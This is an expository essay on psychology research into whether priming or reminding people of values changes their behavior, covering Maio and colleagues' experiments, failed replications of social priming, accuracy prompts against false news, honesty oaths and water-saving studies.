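Hendriks tested whether landscape photographs would change people's attitudes and intentions about recycling, and found no effect among the 108 people in the final analysis. An effect would have been hard to detect because the average attitude to recycling was already 6.2 out of 7. Everyone had also read at the start that the study was about the environment and recycling, which may have activated the value in the control group too.

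### Different sides of the self

People can think of themselves mainly as individuals or mainly as members of families and other groups. Psychologists call this self-construal. In *Different selves, different values*, Verplanken, Trafimow and colleagues (2009) investigated whether self-construal affects which values people use.

In their first study, people who focused on themselves while taking in a set of values spontaneously grouped the individualistic values together in memory, and the values about relationships together. This suggests that a cue can activate several related values at once. For example, filling in a form about her own career might make a woman's independence, ambition and curiosity more accessible together. In the second study, self-construal changed how much weight people implicitly gave to a value-related attribute when they chose among options that differed in several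 ways.

The third study bears most directly on the gap between values and behavior. People's values predicted their intentions better than social norms did when the researchers primed the personal side of the self, but norms predicted better when they primed the collective side. The activation account is testable only if it makes advance predictions of this kind. However, the study measured intentions, which are easier to change than behavior.

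Verplanken and colleagues found similar differences between people from individualistic and collectivistic cultures, and the prime had about the same effect in both groups. One explanation is that culture acts as a constant prime, keeping one side of the self more active in ordinary life. People raised in different cultures might also care about different things.

### Why priming one value might suppress its opposite

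Maio and colleagues predicted that priming achievement would make people less kind. If priming worked only through memory, it would make success easier to think about and have no particular effect on kindness. But they took the circle of values to describe motives that compete within a person. Achievement primes should therefore make people focus on themselves, at the expense of the focus on others that benevolence requires. A student primed this way should be quicker to see a puzzle as a chance to succeed and slower to see a request as a chance to help.

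They tested this in four priming experiments with students at Cardiff University. In Experiments 2 and 3, students unscrambled sentences that contained value words. In Experiments 4 and 5, they memorized value words printed next to positive adjectives such as happy and excellent. Control groups did similar tasks with words for things like furniture, clothes, colors or food.

The experimenters then measured behavior:

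- **Modesty (Experiment 2):** Students compared themselves with the average student on 20 good and 20 bad traits. Most people think they are better than average, and tradition values such as being humble and moderate should reduce this bias.
- **Cleanliness (Experiment 3):** Students worked with a leaky pen and colored a picture of a dolphin with old, sticky crayons. They scored from 1 to 4, with higher scores for asking for a new pen or using the cleaning wipes sooner.
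- **Curiosity (Experiment 4):** Students took a quiz of 48 questions. The score was the number of answers they wanted to know more about, divided by the number they hadn't known.
- **Achievement and helping (Experiment 5):** Students had five minutes to find 24 hidden words. The researcher then explained that he had run out of money and asked whether they would take part in future research unpaid, for anything from 10 minutes to two hours.

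| Experiment | Students | Behavior | Matching prime | Control | Opposing prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 116 | Flattering self-ratings on bad traits (lower is more modest) | 109.6 (tradition) | 116.6 | 121.4 (stimulation) |
| 3 | 58 | Cleanliness | 3.21 (security) | 2.84 | 2.30 (self-direction) |
| 4 | 60 | Curiosity | 0.46 (self-direction) | 0.36 | 0.24 (security) |
| 5 | 107 | Words found, in standard deviations from the average | 0.71 (achievement) | −0.17 | −0.54 (benevolence) |
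| 5 | 107 | Time volunteered, in standard deviations from the average | 0.85 (benevolence) | −0.13 | −0.73 (achievement) |

In every row, the control group falls between the two primed groups, as the theory predicts. But some experiments support the theory more strongly than others.

In Experiment 2, both primed groups differed significantly from the controls on the bad traits, but the three groups hardly differed on the good traits. Maio and colleagues suggest that the habit of claiming good qualities may be too basic for a brief prime to change. They had said beforehand that tradition might affect either kind of trait or both, so more than one pattern of results would have supported their hypothesis. The paper's abstract lists security as the value primed in this experiment, but the students unscrambled sentences about tradition.

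In Experiments 3 and 4, the two primed groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the controls, so we can't be sure from either experiment whether both primes worked or only one. With about 20 students in each group, even a fairly large difference from the controls could have gone undetected.

### Very large effects from a few minutes of memorizing

Experiment 5 produced the clearest results. Students primed with achievement beat the controls at the word search by 0.88 standard deviations, and those primed with benevolence volunteered 0.98 standard deviations more than the controls. Sanderson and McQuilkin, in *Summary of published research*, report that students volunteered an average of around an hour after the benevolence prime, compared with 40 minutes in the control group and 30 minutes after the achievement prime.

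These are very large effects. With a difference of one standard deviation, a randomly chosen student from the primed group would outdo a randomly chosen control about 76 times in 100. The averages and spreads that Maio and colleagues report imply that the choice of prime accounted for about 43 percent of the variation in time volunteered. In Schwartz's money-sharing experiment, people's ratings of benevolence accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in cooperation. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different and questionnaires are noisy. Still, it would be surprising if two short rounds of memorizing words had more effect on helping than a person's concern for others does, so it matters a great deal whether the result can be repeated.

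### Did the primes really suppress anything?

An achievement prime could reduce volunteering without suppressing benevolence, because volunteering takes time that an ambitious student could use for something else.

Suppose a student gives benevolence and achievement a weight of 0.5 each, and both values have an activation of 0.5. Volunteering scores 1 on benevolence and −0.6 on achievement, so it is worth 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. Refusing is worth 0, so the student agrees to help. An achievement prime raises the activation of achievement to 1. Volunteering is now worth 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05, and the student refuses, even though the activation of benevolence has not changed.

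A better test uses a behavior that doesn't go against the primed value. Finding words in a puzzle hurts nobody, so a benevolence prime should reduce it only if the prime makes achievement less active. Using a wipe hardly threatens anyone's independence, nor does asking for the answer to a quiz question threaten anyone's security. In all three cases, people given the opposing prime did less of the behavior than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for the word search and 0.08 for both cleanliness and curiosity). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the prime had no effect, and researchers conventionally require it to be below 0.05.

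The three results are more convincing together than separately. A standard way of combining them gives a probability of roughly 1 in 500 that results this strong would arise by chance, provided that no similar experiments with less favorable results went unpublished. This is reasonable evidence that something lowered these behaviors. It is less certain that the opposition between the values was the cause, because Maio and colleagues didn't prime values that were neither aligned with nor opposed to the behavior they measured. The theory predicts that such primes would have no effect. If thinking about kindness had also made students less tidy, the cause might be that thinking about any unrelated ideal is distracting.

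### More accessible or more important?

If the results are sound, the primes caused the differences between groups, because participants were randomly assigned. A few words with no obvious bearing on a task changed what people did in it, even though everyone had the same options. That is evidence against fixed weights only if the options also looked the same to everyone, and according to Maio and colleagues' own explanation, they didn't. A student whose weights never changed would also try harder at a word search if the prime made it look like a chance to succeed instead of a boring task.

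It is also unclear how much of the effect came from values and how much from single words. The security prime included the word "clean", and the experimenters then measured cleanliness. The self-direction prime included "curiosity" before a test of curiosity, and the benevolence prime included "helpful" before a request for help. The security prime may have made students think only of cleanliness, in which case it would not have made them more careful about other kinds of security, such as locking the door. This objection is weaker for the opposing primes, because no word on the self-direction list obviously suggests being messy.

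The memory task in Experiments 4 and 5 may have made the values seem more important as well as bringing them to mind. Maio and colleagues paired the values with positive adjectives because people already feel positively about them. But seeing ambition next to the word "excellent" might make ambition more attractive, and so more important. The priming experiments measured behavior, not how important the students considered each value afterward, so they can't separate the effect of activation from that of importance.

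Some evidence suggests that people's behavior can change without a change in how important they say a value is. Sanderson and McQuilkin describe a 2001 experiment by Maio and others in which students either wrote about reasons for and against equality or solved anagrams of related words, such as fair and balance. Those who wrote about reasons favored their own group less in a later game, but the two groups didn't differ in how important they rated equality. Students who solved the anagrams didn't choose the equal option significantly more or less often than a control group that did neither task.

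A shift in behavior that lasts for one laboratory session may not reflect a change in values. A student who volunteers for an hour after memorizing the word "helpful" may care about other people no more than he did that morning, and may refuse the same request the next day. Sanderson and McQuilkin, who compiled their summary for charities, believe that repeatedly engaging a value makes it more important to people in the long run, but they acknowledge that studies like these mostly examine short-term effects. To find out whether priming changes values, researchers would have to prime people many times and measure how important their values are to them long after the last prime had worn off.

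## Do the priming results hold up when repeated?

The most direct test of value priming, *Two pre-registered priming studies to unpackage value and behavior correlations*, used several established priming methods across two experiments, one with a large online sample and the other with a sample of the general population. The researchers found no strong and consistent effect of priming on people's values or on their choices or intentions.

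People's values still correlated with their choices, as in earlier research. The priming experiments were supposed to show that values cause such choices. The 2024 paper *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* still cites Verplanken and Holland's six studies as evidence that they do.

The failure to find strong and consistent effects doesn't rule out a small effect or an effect on only some people. Verplanken and Holland's account predicts that a prime will affect only people who already care about the value.

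### An effect only on people who care?

In *Subliminal Influence on Generosity*, Andersson, Miettinen and colleagues (2016) tested a prediction of this kind with 307 people in Turku, Finland. Each participant made ten decisions about how to divide 20 euros between themselves and a charity, knowing that one decision, drawn at random, would count for real. Before each decision, two words flashed on the screen for 17 milliseconds each, between rows of symbols that made them harder to see. One group saw words related to universalism and the other saw neutral words. Most participants had filled in a values questionnaire a week earlier.

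| Participants | Average donation after neutral words (euros) | Average donation after universalism words (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9.84 | 10.28 |
| Above-median universalism | 10.38 | 11.62 |
| Below-median universalism | 9.10 | 8.96 |

The overall difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). People who cared more than most about universalism gave about 12 percent more after the prime, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.08 on one test and 0.14 on another). It became significant when the researchers adjusted for personality and for how well people knew and liked each charity.

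Showing that the prime works better on people who care requires comparing its effects in the two halves of the sample. The prime raised donations by 1.24 euros in the half who cared more and lowered them by 0.13 euros in the other half. Based on the standard errors Andersson and colleagues report, I calculate that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six. Their own test of the difference was significant with only some of the adjustments.

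Some participants could also read the words. After the donations, the researchers flashed the words again and paid people for typing them correctly. When they excluded everyone who recognized at least one word, the effect in the upper half was no longer significant in many analyses. Perhaps only people who consciously read the words responded to them. But participants in the universalism group recognized more of their words than the neutral group did, possibly because the prime had made those words come to mind more easily. In that case, the exclusion removed the people on whom the prime had worked best.

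Andersson and colleagues also describe a related experiment with visible words, in which people competed in teams. Primes for universalism and benevolence made people with prosocial values work harder for their team, and made people who valued power and achievement work less hard. The researchers hadn't predicted the second effect, and the activation model doesn't easily explain it, because priming a value should have no effect on people who give it no weight.

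### How often would a real effect show up?

An experiment can fail even if priming works, so we need to know how often to expect this before we count failures. That depends on statistical power, the probability that a study will find a significant effect when there is a real effect of a given size.

Dai (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, pooled 351 studies and estimated an average effect of d = 0.37. Suppose this is the true effect, and a researcher compares 36 primed people with 36 controls, groups about as large as those in the experiment by Maio and colleagues that measured volunteering. Because people differ, the estimate of d will vary from study to study, with a standard error of about √(1/36 + 1/36) = 0.24. To be significant, the estimate has to be about twice that, or 0.47. Chance would have to push the estimate at least 0.10 above the true effect, which happens in about 34 percent of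 such studies. The rest would find no significant effect even though the prime worked. To get a significant result nine times in ten, the researcher would need about 155 people in each group.

We therefore learn little from a single small replication that fails. A run of small studies that all succeed is suspicious, because if each has one chance in three of succeeding, four will all succeed only about one time in 80. The experiments by Maio and colleagues were less vulnerable to this problem than their size suggests, because they also compared primes for opposing values. If each prime shifts behavior by 0.37 in its own direction, the two primed groups differ by 0.74, and a comparison of 36 people with 36 others will detect that difference almost nine times in ten.

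### Seventy attempts at close replication

A close replication follows the original procedure as exactly as possible with new participants. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) collected 70 close replications of 49 findings. All the original experiments used incidental cues to influence people's thoughts, attitudes or behavior. In one well-known example, people who had thought about professors did better on a trivia test than people who had thought about soccer hooligans. The replications averaged 434 participants, compared with 63 in the original studies.

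In 94 percent of the replications, the effect was smaller than in the original. Only 12 of the 70, or 17 percent, found a significant effect in the original direction. All 12 were among the 18 replications that had at least one of the original authors on the team. None of the 52 replications by independent teams succeeded.

| Replication team | Replications | Significant in the original direction | Average d |
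|---|---|---|---|
| Included an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Independent | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

Low power can't explain the second row. Even if each independent replication had only a one-in-three chance of succeeding, the probability of all 52 failing would be less than one in a billion. Low power also doesn't pull an average toward zero, because chance raises some estimates and lowers others. The independent teams' average has a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) of −0.03 to 0.03.

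The original authors may have done so much better because they knew details of the procedure that the published articles left out, because they had more freedom or more reason to analyze the data in a favorable way, or both. Two other findings fit the second explanation better. Only one of the 27 preregistered replications succeeded, compared with 11 of the 43 others. The successful replications were also smaller, with a median of 60 participants against 132 for the failures, even though larger samples should make a real effect easier to detect.

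Mac Giolla and colleagues left out experiments that measured only whether a prime makes related ideas more accessible, so their results don't cast doubt on the finding that people recognize "nurse" faster after "doctor". The failed replications concern the later step in the activation account, in which an accessible idea changes what people do. Most of the primes were not values, so the review applies to value priming only if primes for values work the same way as primes for professors or old age.

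### The Ten Commandments

Some of the failed replications concern moral ideas. In a 2008 experiment by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely, students wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. They then searched grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10. Some students could tear out the page and report their own score, with a chance of winning 10 dollars for each grid they claimed to have solved. Among these students, those who had recalled books claimed 4.22 grids on average and those who had recalled commandments claimed 2.77 (d = 0.48). Students who couldn't cheat solved about 3.1 in both groups, so the commandments seemed to have eliminated cheating.

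Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment with a protocol that Mazar, Amir and Ariely had approved. The main analysis covered 4,674 students at 19 laboratories. Among those who could cheat, students who had recalled commandments claimed 0.11 more grids on average than those who had recalled books. This difference was in the opposite of the predicted direction and well within the range of chance (d = −0.04). The results varied no more between laboratories than chance would produce. The commandments also didn't reduce claims more in laboratories with more religious students, where one would expect them to mean more.

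However, students in the replication hardly cheated, so a moral prime had little cheating to prevent. After recalling books, students who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who couldn't, compared with 1.16 in the original experiment. So the replication is strong evidence that the original result isn't reliable, but weaker evidence that a moral prime wouldn't restrain people who were about to cheat.

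The same students also unscrambled sentences, a priming method that Maio and colleagues used in two of their value experiments. For some students 80 percent of the sentences described hostile acts, and for others 20 percent did. All the students then read about a man whose behavior might seem hostile and judged his character. *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)* (McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues, 2018) found that the share of hostile sentences had no practically detectable effect on these judgments.

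### Money and bankers

Reminders of money resemble primes for Schwartz's power value because that value includes control of resources. Early experiments suggested that such reminders make people work harder on difficult tasks and help others less. Medical Xpress' *Systematic research investigates effects of money on thinking, behavior* (2017) describes three later experiments by Eugene Caruso and colleagues, who found inconsistent effects across several measures of self-sufficient thinking and behavior. Other researchers had reported that reminders of money make people more conservative. Discover's *Social Priming* discusses four large experiments in which Doug Rohrer, Harold Pashler and Christine Harris could not reproduce that effect.

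An experiment with bankers is more informative about activation, because a later team checked whether the prime had brought the intended ideas to mind. In the original study, published in 2014, Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal asked 128 employees of a large bank questions about either their jobs (the prime) or unrelated matters. The employees then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, for up to 20 dollars per winning toss. *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us* (Collins, 2022) gives the share of tosses reported as wins as 51.6 percent for unprimed bankers, about what honest people would report, and 58.2 percent for primed bankers. Cohn and his colleagues concluded that the culture of banking undermines honesty.

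Collins points out that, without any banking prime, other professionals reported winning 59.8 percent of tosses and students 57.9 percent. By that standard, the unprimed bankers were unusually honest and the primed ones were ordinary. The same data could therefore support a headline about how honest bankers are outside work, although Collins thinks both readings are interpretations of noise.

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the task with 620 bankers in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. The prime did not significantly increase dishonesty in either group. With 620 people, they would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the original.

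They also asked the bankers to complete word fragments, some of which could become banking words such as "credit" and "branch". In the Asia Pacific group, primed bankers produced an average of 1.7 banking words out of four, significantly more than the unprimed bankers' 1.4. The questions had therefore brought banking to mind without making the bankers noticeably less honest. In the Middle East, the prime didn't increase the number of banking words, possibly because the fragments were badly chosen for that region. Many people completed the fragment meant for "broker" as "cooker", a local word for a stove.

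The bankers also rated their own materialism. In the original study, primed bankers rated themselves as more materialistic, and bankers with higher ratings claimed somewhat more wins, so the prime might have worked by making money more important to them. Rahwan and colleagues found no significant increase in materialism in either of their groups.

Cohn and his colleagues replied that their study had become famous, which might have influenced both the participants and which banks agreed to take part. About 30 percent of the Asia Pacific bankers said they knew of such research, but among those who didn't, primed bankers reported 5.3 wins and unprimed bankers 5.2, which is not a significant difference. The concern about the banks is harder to dismiss, because those that feared an embarrassing result had good reason to refuse. *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019), from the Max Planck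 Institute for Human Development, reports that only two of the 27 institutions approached took part. Both were commercial banks, whereas the banks in the original study also did investment banking and trading.

### Why meta-analyses still find an effect

The average effect of 0.37 in Dai's meta-analysis is hard to reconcile with the average of zero in 52 independent replications. Publication bias is one possible reason for the difference.

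If every study compared 36 people with 36 others and journals published only significant results in the predicted direction, the published effects would average about 0.63 if the true effect were 0.37 and about 0.56 if it were zero. The published average would therefore be nearly the same whether or not priming works.

Journals do publish some failures, which lowers the average published effect. Suppose researchers run 1,000 studies of a prime that does nothing. About 25 will be significant in the predicted direction. If journals publish all of these and 13 of the failures, the average published effect will be about 0.37.

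But this explanation requires about 25 unpublished studies for each published one, or almost 9,000 for a meta-analysis of 351, which is hard to believe. The number falls quickly if researchers also choose what to report within each study. If a study has five unrelated measures of behavior and there is no real effect, the chance that at least one measure will be significant in the predicted direction is about 12 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for a single measure. Fewer than five unpublished studies are then needed for each published one. Researchers can also add participants until the result is significant, or drop participants whose results don't fit the prediction.

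Dai applied various adjustments for publication bias, and the estimate remained stable. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that no correction method is perfect, and that how well each one works depends on how common questionable practices are in the field, which nobody knows.

The meta-analyses also contain evidence for the activation account. An earlier meta-analysis of experiments with incidentally presented words found stronger effects when people valued the behavior or goal in question. We would expect this if activation multiplies a value's weight, and publication bias alone doesn't obviously explain it. But researchers who predicted this difference had as much incentive to find it as to find the main effect. Dai's results are also more complicated, because lowering the value of a behavior weakened only the effect of primes that named a behavior.

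Replications can also mislead because, as the economist Vu shows, the way researchers usually choose the sample size makes them fail more often than intended. Suppose an original study reports d = 0.72, the average among the originals that Mac Giolla and colleagues collected. A team that wants a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect that large will recruit about 41 people per group. If the true effect is only 0.37, the team's chance of success is below 40 percent. Vu estimates that problems of this kind explain two thirds of the gap between the intended and actual success rates in psychology. These problems can explain why a replication of a real effect isn't significant, but not why the average effect in independent replications is zero.

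A better objection is that the independent teams tested only 35 findings and may have picked ones they already doubted. A random sample of priming experiments might replicate more often. Replication Index, a website about the reliability of psychology, cites a 2026 study by Tyner and colleagues in which about half of the originally significant claims replicated. Priming would have to replicate far more often outside those 35 findings to reach that rate. Until someone tests a random sample, the replications are a better guide than the meta-analyses, because the teams committed to a hypothesis and a method that someone else had already published.

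### Can defenders of priming explain the failures?

Some defenders argue that priming takes skill that the independent teams lacked. Mac Giolla and colleagues respond that more than 160 researchers worked on the independent replications, so the skill would have to be very rare. Defenders could test their claim by training independent teams and having them preregister their replications.

Others say that the effects of primes depend on culture and setting, so a failed replication reveals a condition the effect needs rather than refuting it. This is reasonable for one failure, but it becomes untestable if defenders name the condition only after seeing the result. It also suggests that effects should vary between replications, because some teams would meet the condition by luck and others wouldn't. But chance alone could explain nearly all the variation among the 52 independent replications.

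A prime may also mean different things to different people. *The Effects of Activating the Money Concept on Perseverance*, which reports effects of money primes on children, attributes a failed replication to differences in what money meant to the participants. Money might suggest security to someone who has been poor and status to someone who has always been rich. Researchers could test this by asking people before the experiment what money means to them and using the answers to predict who will respond to the prime.

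For value priming, the most important neglected condition is how much people care about the value, because Verplanken and Holland proposed it long before the failures. A replication that ignores it might average people who respond to the prime with people who don't, which would shrink the effect but not remove it. If a prime had an effect of 0.37 on half the participants and none on the rest, the average would still be about 0.19. For the average to be as low as 0.03, the top of the confidence interval for the independent replications, the prime would have to work on only about 8 percent of people.

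The average effect could also be zero if a prime moved some people in the opposite direction, as in the team contest that Andersson and colleagues describe. A preregistered experiment could test for this by measuring people's values first. It would need about 1,200 participants, roughly four times as many as the donation experiment, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.37 between the prime's effects on people above and below the median.

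Perhaps the primes were too weak. Collins notes that answering a few questions about banking is very different from working in a bank, where people see their colleagues' behavior every day. The failed replications are therefore not good evidence that situations have no effect on people's values. But this doesn't support the original experiments, which reported large effects from cues just as weak. Defenders of priming can point to field studies, such as one in which researchers primed achievement with a picture of a woman winning a race and measured how much money call-center workers raised. However, *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* raises the same doubts about the field studies as about the laboratory studies.

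Researchers can test whether the primes were too weak by using stronger cues. *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting* reports three replications of experiments on whether people prefer a small reward soon or a larger one later. Showing people pictures of a recession made no difference, even when the researchers accounted for how poor participants had been as children. Asking people to think about their own death made no difference either. But asking them to imagine positive or negative future events did change their preferences, by almost exactly as much as in the original study.

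## Do open reminders of a value work better than subtle cues?

The failed priming replications suggest that slight cues rarely change behavior. But the activation account is about what happens once a value is on someone's mind, however it got there. Researchers can also bring a value to mind openly, such as by asking people why honesty matters or having them promise to be honest. This leaves little doubt that the value was active, but it also makes it easier for participants to guess what the researcher hopes to see.

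The largest tests suggest that open reminders have a small effect. Reminders about accuracy made people less willing to share false news in 20 experiments with almost 27,000 participants. In an experiment with more than 21,000 participants, about half of the 21 honesty oaths tested reduced cheating. Independent replications of subtle primes found no effect on average. However, these studies measured different behaviors, so comparing their results is not a controlled test of open reminders against subtle cues.

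### Values without reasons

In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) proposed that values are truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions. In *The Use of Social Values*, Frost (2006) cites an observation that nobody tells children to be a little bit honest. A child who never hears anyone argue against honesty has little need to work out arguments for it. On this view, people's attachment to a value rests on strong feelings and memories of acting on it, so someone may be sure that equality matters and still struggle to say why.

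If that is right, asking people for the reasons behind their values should unsettle those values. Maio and Olson found that analyzing reasons changed how important people rated their values, but only if the researchers had not first given them supporting arguments. Arguments also seem to protect a value from attack. In *The vulnerability of values to attack*, Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) found that a message attacking equality persuaded people less if they had already thought of their own arguments.

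People might fail to act on their values partly because they lack reasons for them. Someone who can't say why equality matters may give it up easily when it conflicts with his interests. Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001), in *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, tested this by comparing people who thought about their reasons for a value with people who were only thinking about the value itself. In the equality experiment mentioned earlier, people who had listed reasons divided points between two teams more equally than people who had only rated the value's importance, despite a strong incentive to favor their own team. In another experiment, people who had thought about the reasons for their view of helpfulness later helped more than people who had rated how positively they felt about it.

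Activation alone doesn't explain these results, because rating a value also brings it to mind. Maio and colleagues concluded that the reasons did not affect behavior by making equality more important to people or easier to recall. This seems to conflict with the 1998 finding that analyzing reasons changes importance ratings, but the average could have stayed the same if some people's ratings rose and others' fell.

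### Reasons or examples?

Some participants in the 2001 study had included a concrete example among their reasons, such as affirmative action at work, and they acted on the value more than those who hadn't, so the examples may have mattered more than the reasons. Maio, Hahn and colleagues investigated this in *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (2009), using two examples of discrimination in hiring. The familiar example was a choice between a man and a woman for a senior post, and the unusual one was a choice between a left-handed and a right-handed candidate. Nearly all the students they asked considered both kinds of discrimination unacceptable.

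In the first experiment, 90 students spent seven minutes listing either reasons why equality mattered in one of these cases or reasons for liking their favorite drink. The second experiment, with 60 school pupils, used stories instead of lists. Some pupils read about a cobblestone floor that made it hard for female candidates to walk in heels, others read about a badly placed lectern that hampered left-handed candidates, and the rest read nothing. Everyone then rated the importance of equality, which brought the value to mind, before dividing points between two teams.

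| Example | Favoritism, Experiment 1 | Importance of equality, Experiment 1 | Favoritism, Experiment 2 | Importance of equality, Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 34.3 | 5.83 | 13.4 | 6.05 |
| Left- and right-handers | 53.6 | 5.57 | 30.4 | 6.00 |
| None | 54.9 | 5.50 | 43.4 | 6.22 |

A favoritism score of 0 means an equal division, and 72 means the greatest possible bias toward one's own team. In both experiments, people given the familiar example were fairer than those in the other two groups. Reasons about left-handed candidates made almost no difference, so having reasons was not enough. Reasons weren't necessary either, since the pupils who read about women in heels hadn't listed any. The importance ratings hardly differed.

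Maio and colleagues think the familiar example made people more likely to see the division of points as a question of equality. Discrimination against women is closely linked to equality in memory, whereas thinking about left-handers may just as easily lead to thoughts of sports. If they are right, a value can be important and active and still not affect a choice, because the person doesn't connect the value to the choice. The example would then have changed how well an equal division seemed to serve equality, not how much weight people gave equality, so fixed weights could also explain the result.

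The effects are very large for such a short exercise, though. In the first experiment, the familiar example reduced favoritism by about 0.8 standard deviations compared with the control group, and each group had only about 30 students. Other priming experiments with samples of this size have failed to replicate, so it would be unwise to rely on these results without an independent replication.

### Do people forget that accuracy matters to them?

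Research on false news has much larger samples. Most people say it is important to share only accurate news, and many can tell true headlines from false ones when asked. Yet they often share false ones. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* compares two explanations. People may forget to consider accuracy, or they may share falsehoods knowingly, for example to provoke others. A reminder should make a difference only in the first case.

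Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, pooled all 20 relevant experiments their group completed between 2017 and 2020. They included 11 unpublished experiments and analyzed all 20 in the same way, so publication bias is not a concern. In the most common version, participants first judged whether a single neutral headline was accurate. This is less open than a pledge, because people may not have known why they were doing it. Other versions asked people how important accuracy was to them, or told them that most others considered it very important. Participants then said how likely they would be to share true and false headlines.

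On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness to share false headlines was 0.341 without a prompt and 0.309 with one, a fall of about 10 percent. Willingness to share true headlines rose from 0.396 to 0.404, which could be due to chance. Because the gap between true and false headlines was small without a prompt, these changes widened it by about 70 percent.

An independent, preregistered replication of one experiment on COVID-19 headlines found a weaker effect (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021, *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*). The first 701 participants showed no significant effect (p = 0.67). After the researchers added 882 more, the effect was significant (p = 0.017) but tiny. The difference between sharing true and false headlines was 0.14 standard deviations with the accuracy prompt and 0.10 without it. Testing twice raises the risk of a false positive, but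 0.017 is still below 0.025, which is half the usual threshold.

Later work supports a small effect. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* reports a joint analysis of 21 studies by researchers who disagreed about whether the prompts work on American conservatives. They found an improvement among conservatives in all 70 versions of the analysis. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) describes trials on 33 million Facebook users and about 76,000 Twitter users. Ads reminding people to think about accuracy reduced actual sharing of misinformation, and the effects were about as large as those of other online ads.

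This is good evidence that some people share false news because they aren't thinking about accuracy, but weaker evidence that the value itself was inactive. Suppose a woman sees a damaging headline about a politician she dislikes and doesn't stop to ask whether it is true. After a prompt, she asks, decides it is probably false, and doesn't share it. She may have cared about accuracy just as much before the prompt and lacked only the judgment that this headline was false.

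The activation model also predicts that a reminder will affect people more if they care more about accuracy. Pennycook and Rand found no robust difference of this kind. That counts somewhat against the model, but nearly everyone says accuracy is important, so their answers may have varied too little to reveal one.

### Promising to be honest

Honesty oaths exist for professionals such as MBA graduates and Dutch bankers, but studies of such oaths have had mixed results, according to IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior*. Zickfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, therefore compared 21 oaths that 44 researchers had helped propose and select. In their experiment, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online game for money in which they could evade tax. Ten oaths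 significantly increased tax compliance compared with no oath, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. If no oath had worked, we would expect only about one of the 21 to reach significance by chance.

Zickfeld and colleagues conclude that the content of the oath matters. This suggests that the oaths did more than bring honesty to mind, since all 21 presumably did that and would otherwise have worked about equally well. An oath also gives people a new reason to comply, even if the strength of their values never varies, because someone who hides income after swearing to be honest has broken her word as well as evaded tax.

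A retracted 2012 paper by Lisa Shu and colleagues can't be used to support activation. Signing a form before filling it in seems like a simpler way to keep honesty in mind, and the paper reported that people were more honest if they signed at the top instead of the bottom. One of its experiments used mileage reports from customers of a car insurer. The team could not reproduce the effect in 2020, and in 2021 other researchers presented strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The journal then retracted the paper.

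### Noticing one's own lapses

Some reminders draw people's attention to themselves instead of to a value. In a small 1976 experiment, Edward Diener and Mark Wallbom told students to stop working on a test when a bell rang, then left them alone. Of the students who sat facing a mirror and listened to their own recorded voice, 7 percent cheated by working past the bell, compared with 71 percent of the others. Perhaps the mirror led them to compare their behavior with standards they already had, much as attention to the self led Verplanken and Holland's participants to act on their central values. But a mirror could also make people feel watched.

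Dickerson and colleagues drew people's attention to a specific failing. They approached 80 women leaving a university swimming pool, all of whom said they favored saving water. One group answered questions reminding them that they sometimes wasted water in the shower. Another signed a flyer urging others to take shorter showers. A third did both, which the researchers expected to make them feel like hypocrites, and a control group did neither. A second experimenter, who didn't know which group each woman was in, secretly timed their showers.

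Women who did both, the hypocrisy group, showered for an average of 221 seconds, compared with 302 seconds in the control group. The other two groups averaged between 240 and 250 seconds. Dickerson and colleagues attribute the result to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions contradict their beliefs. The statistical support is weak. The hypocrisy group differed significantly only from the control group, and the overall difference among the four groups was not significant.

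The results on the second measure, whether the women turned off the water while soaping, fit a plain reminder better than hypocrisy. In each of the three treated groups, 14 of 20 women turned it off, compared with 7 of 20 controls. Answering the questions or signing the flyer alone worked as well as doing both. Dickerson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out priming, but they think it less likely because only the hypocrisy group took significantly shorter showers than the controls.

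Even the controls had just told the experimenter that they favored conservation, and the shower room had a large sign with a request to turn off the water while soaping. Asking people about conservation in general apparently did less to save water than talking with them about showers. Similarly, in the experiments on equality, thinking about the value helped less than thinking about a familiar case of it.

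### From car-sharing to recycling

If a reminder activates a broad value, it should also affect behavior that it doesn't mention. Evans, Maio and others tested this in 2013 by giving people information about car-sharing and then observing whether they recycled paper or threw it in a waste bin. Sanderson and McQuilkin report the results of an experiment with 50 people:

| Information | Paper recycled |
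|---|---|
| Environmental benefits of car-sharing | 83% |
| Environmental and financial benefits | 50% |
| General facts about travel (control) | 39% |
| Financial benefits of car-sharing | 15% |

The groups were small, so 83 percent was probably 10 of 12 people and 39 percent was probably 5 of 13. If one more person in the environmental group had used the waste bin, the difference between these groups would no longer be significant by a standard test. But Evans and colleagues found the same difference in a separate experiment, so chance is a less likely explanation.

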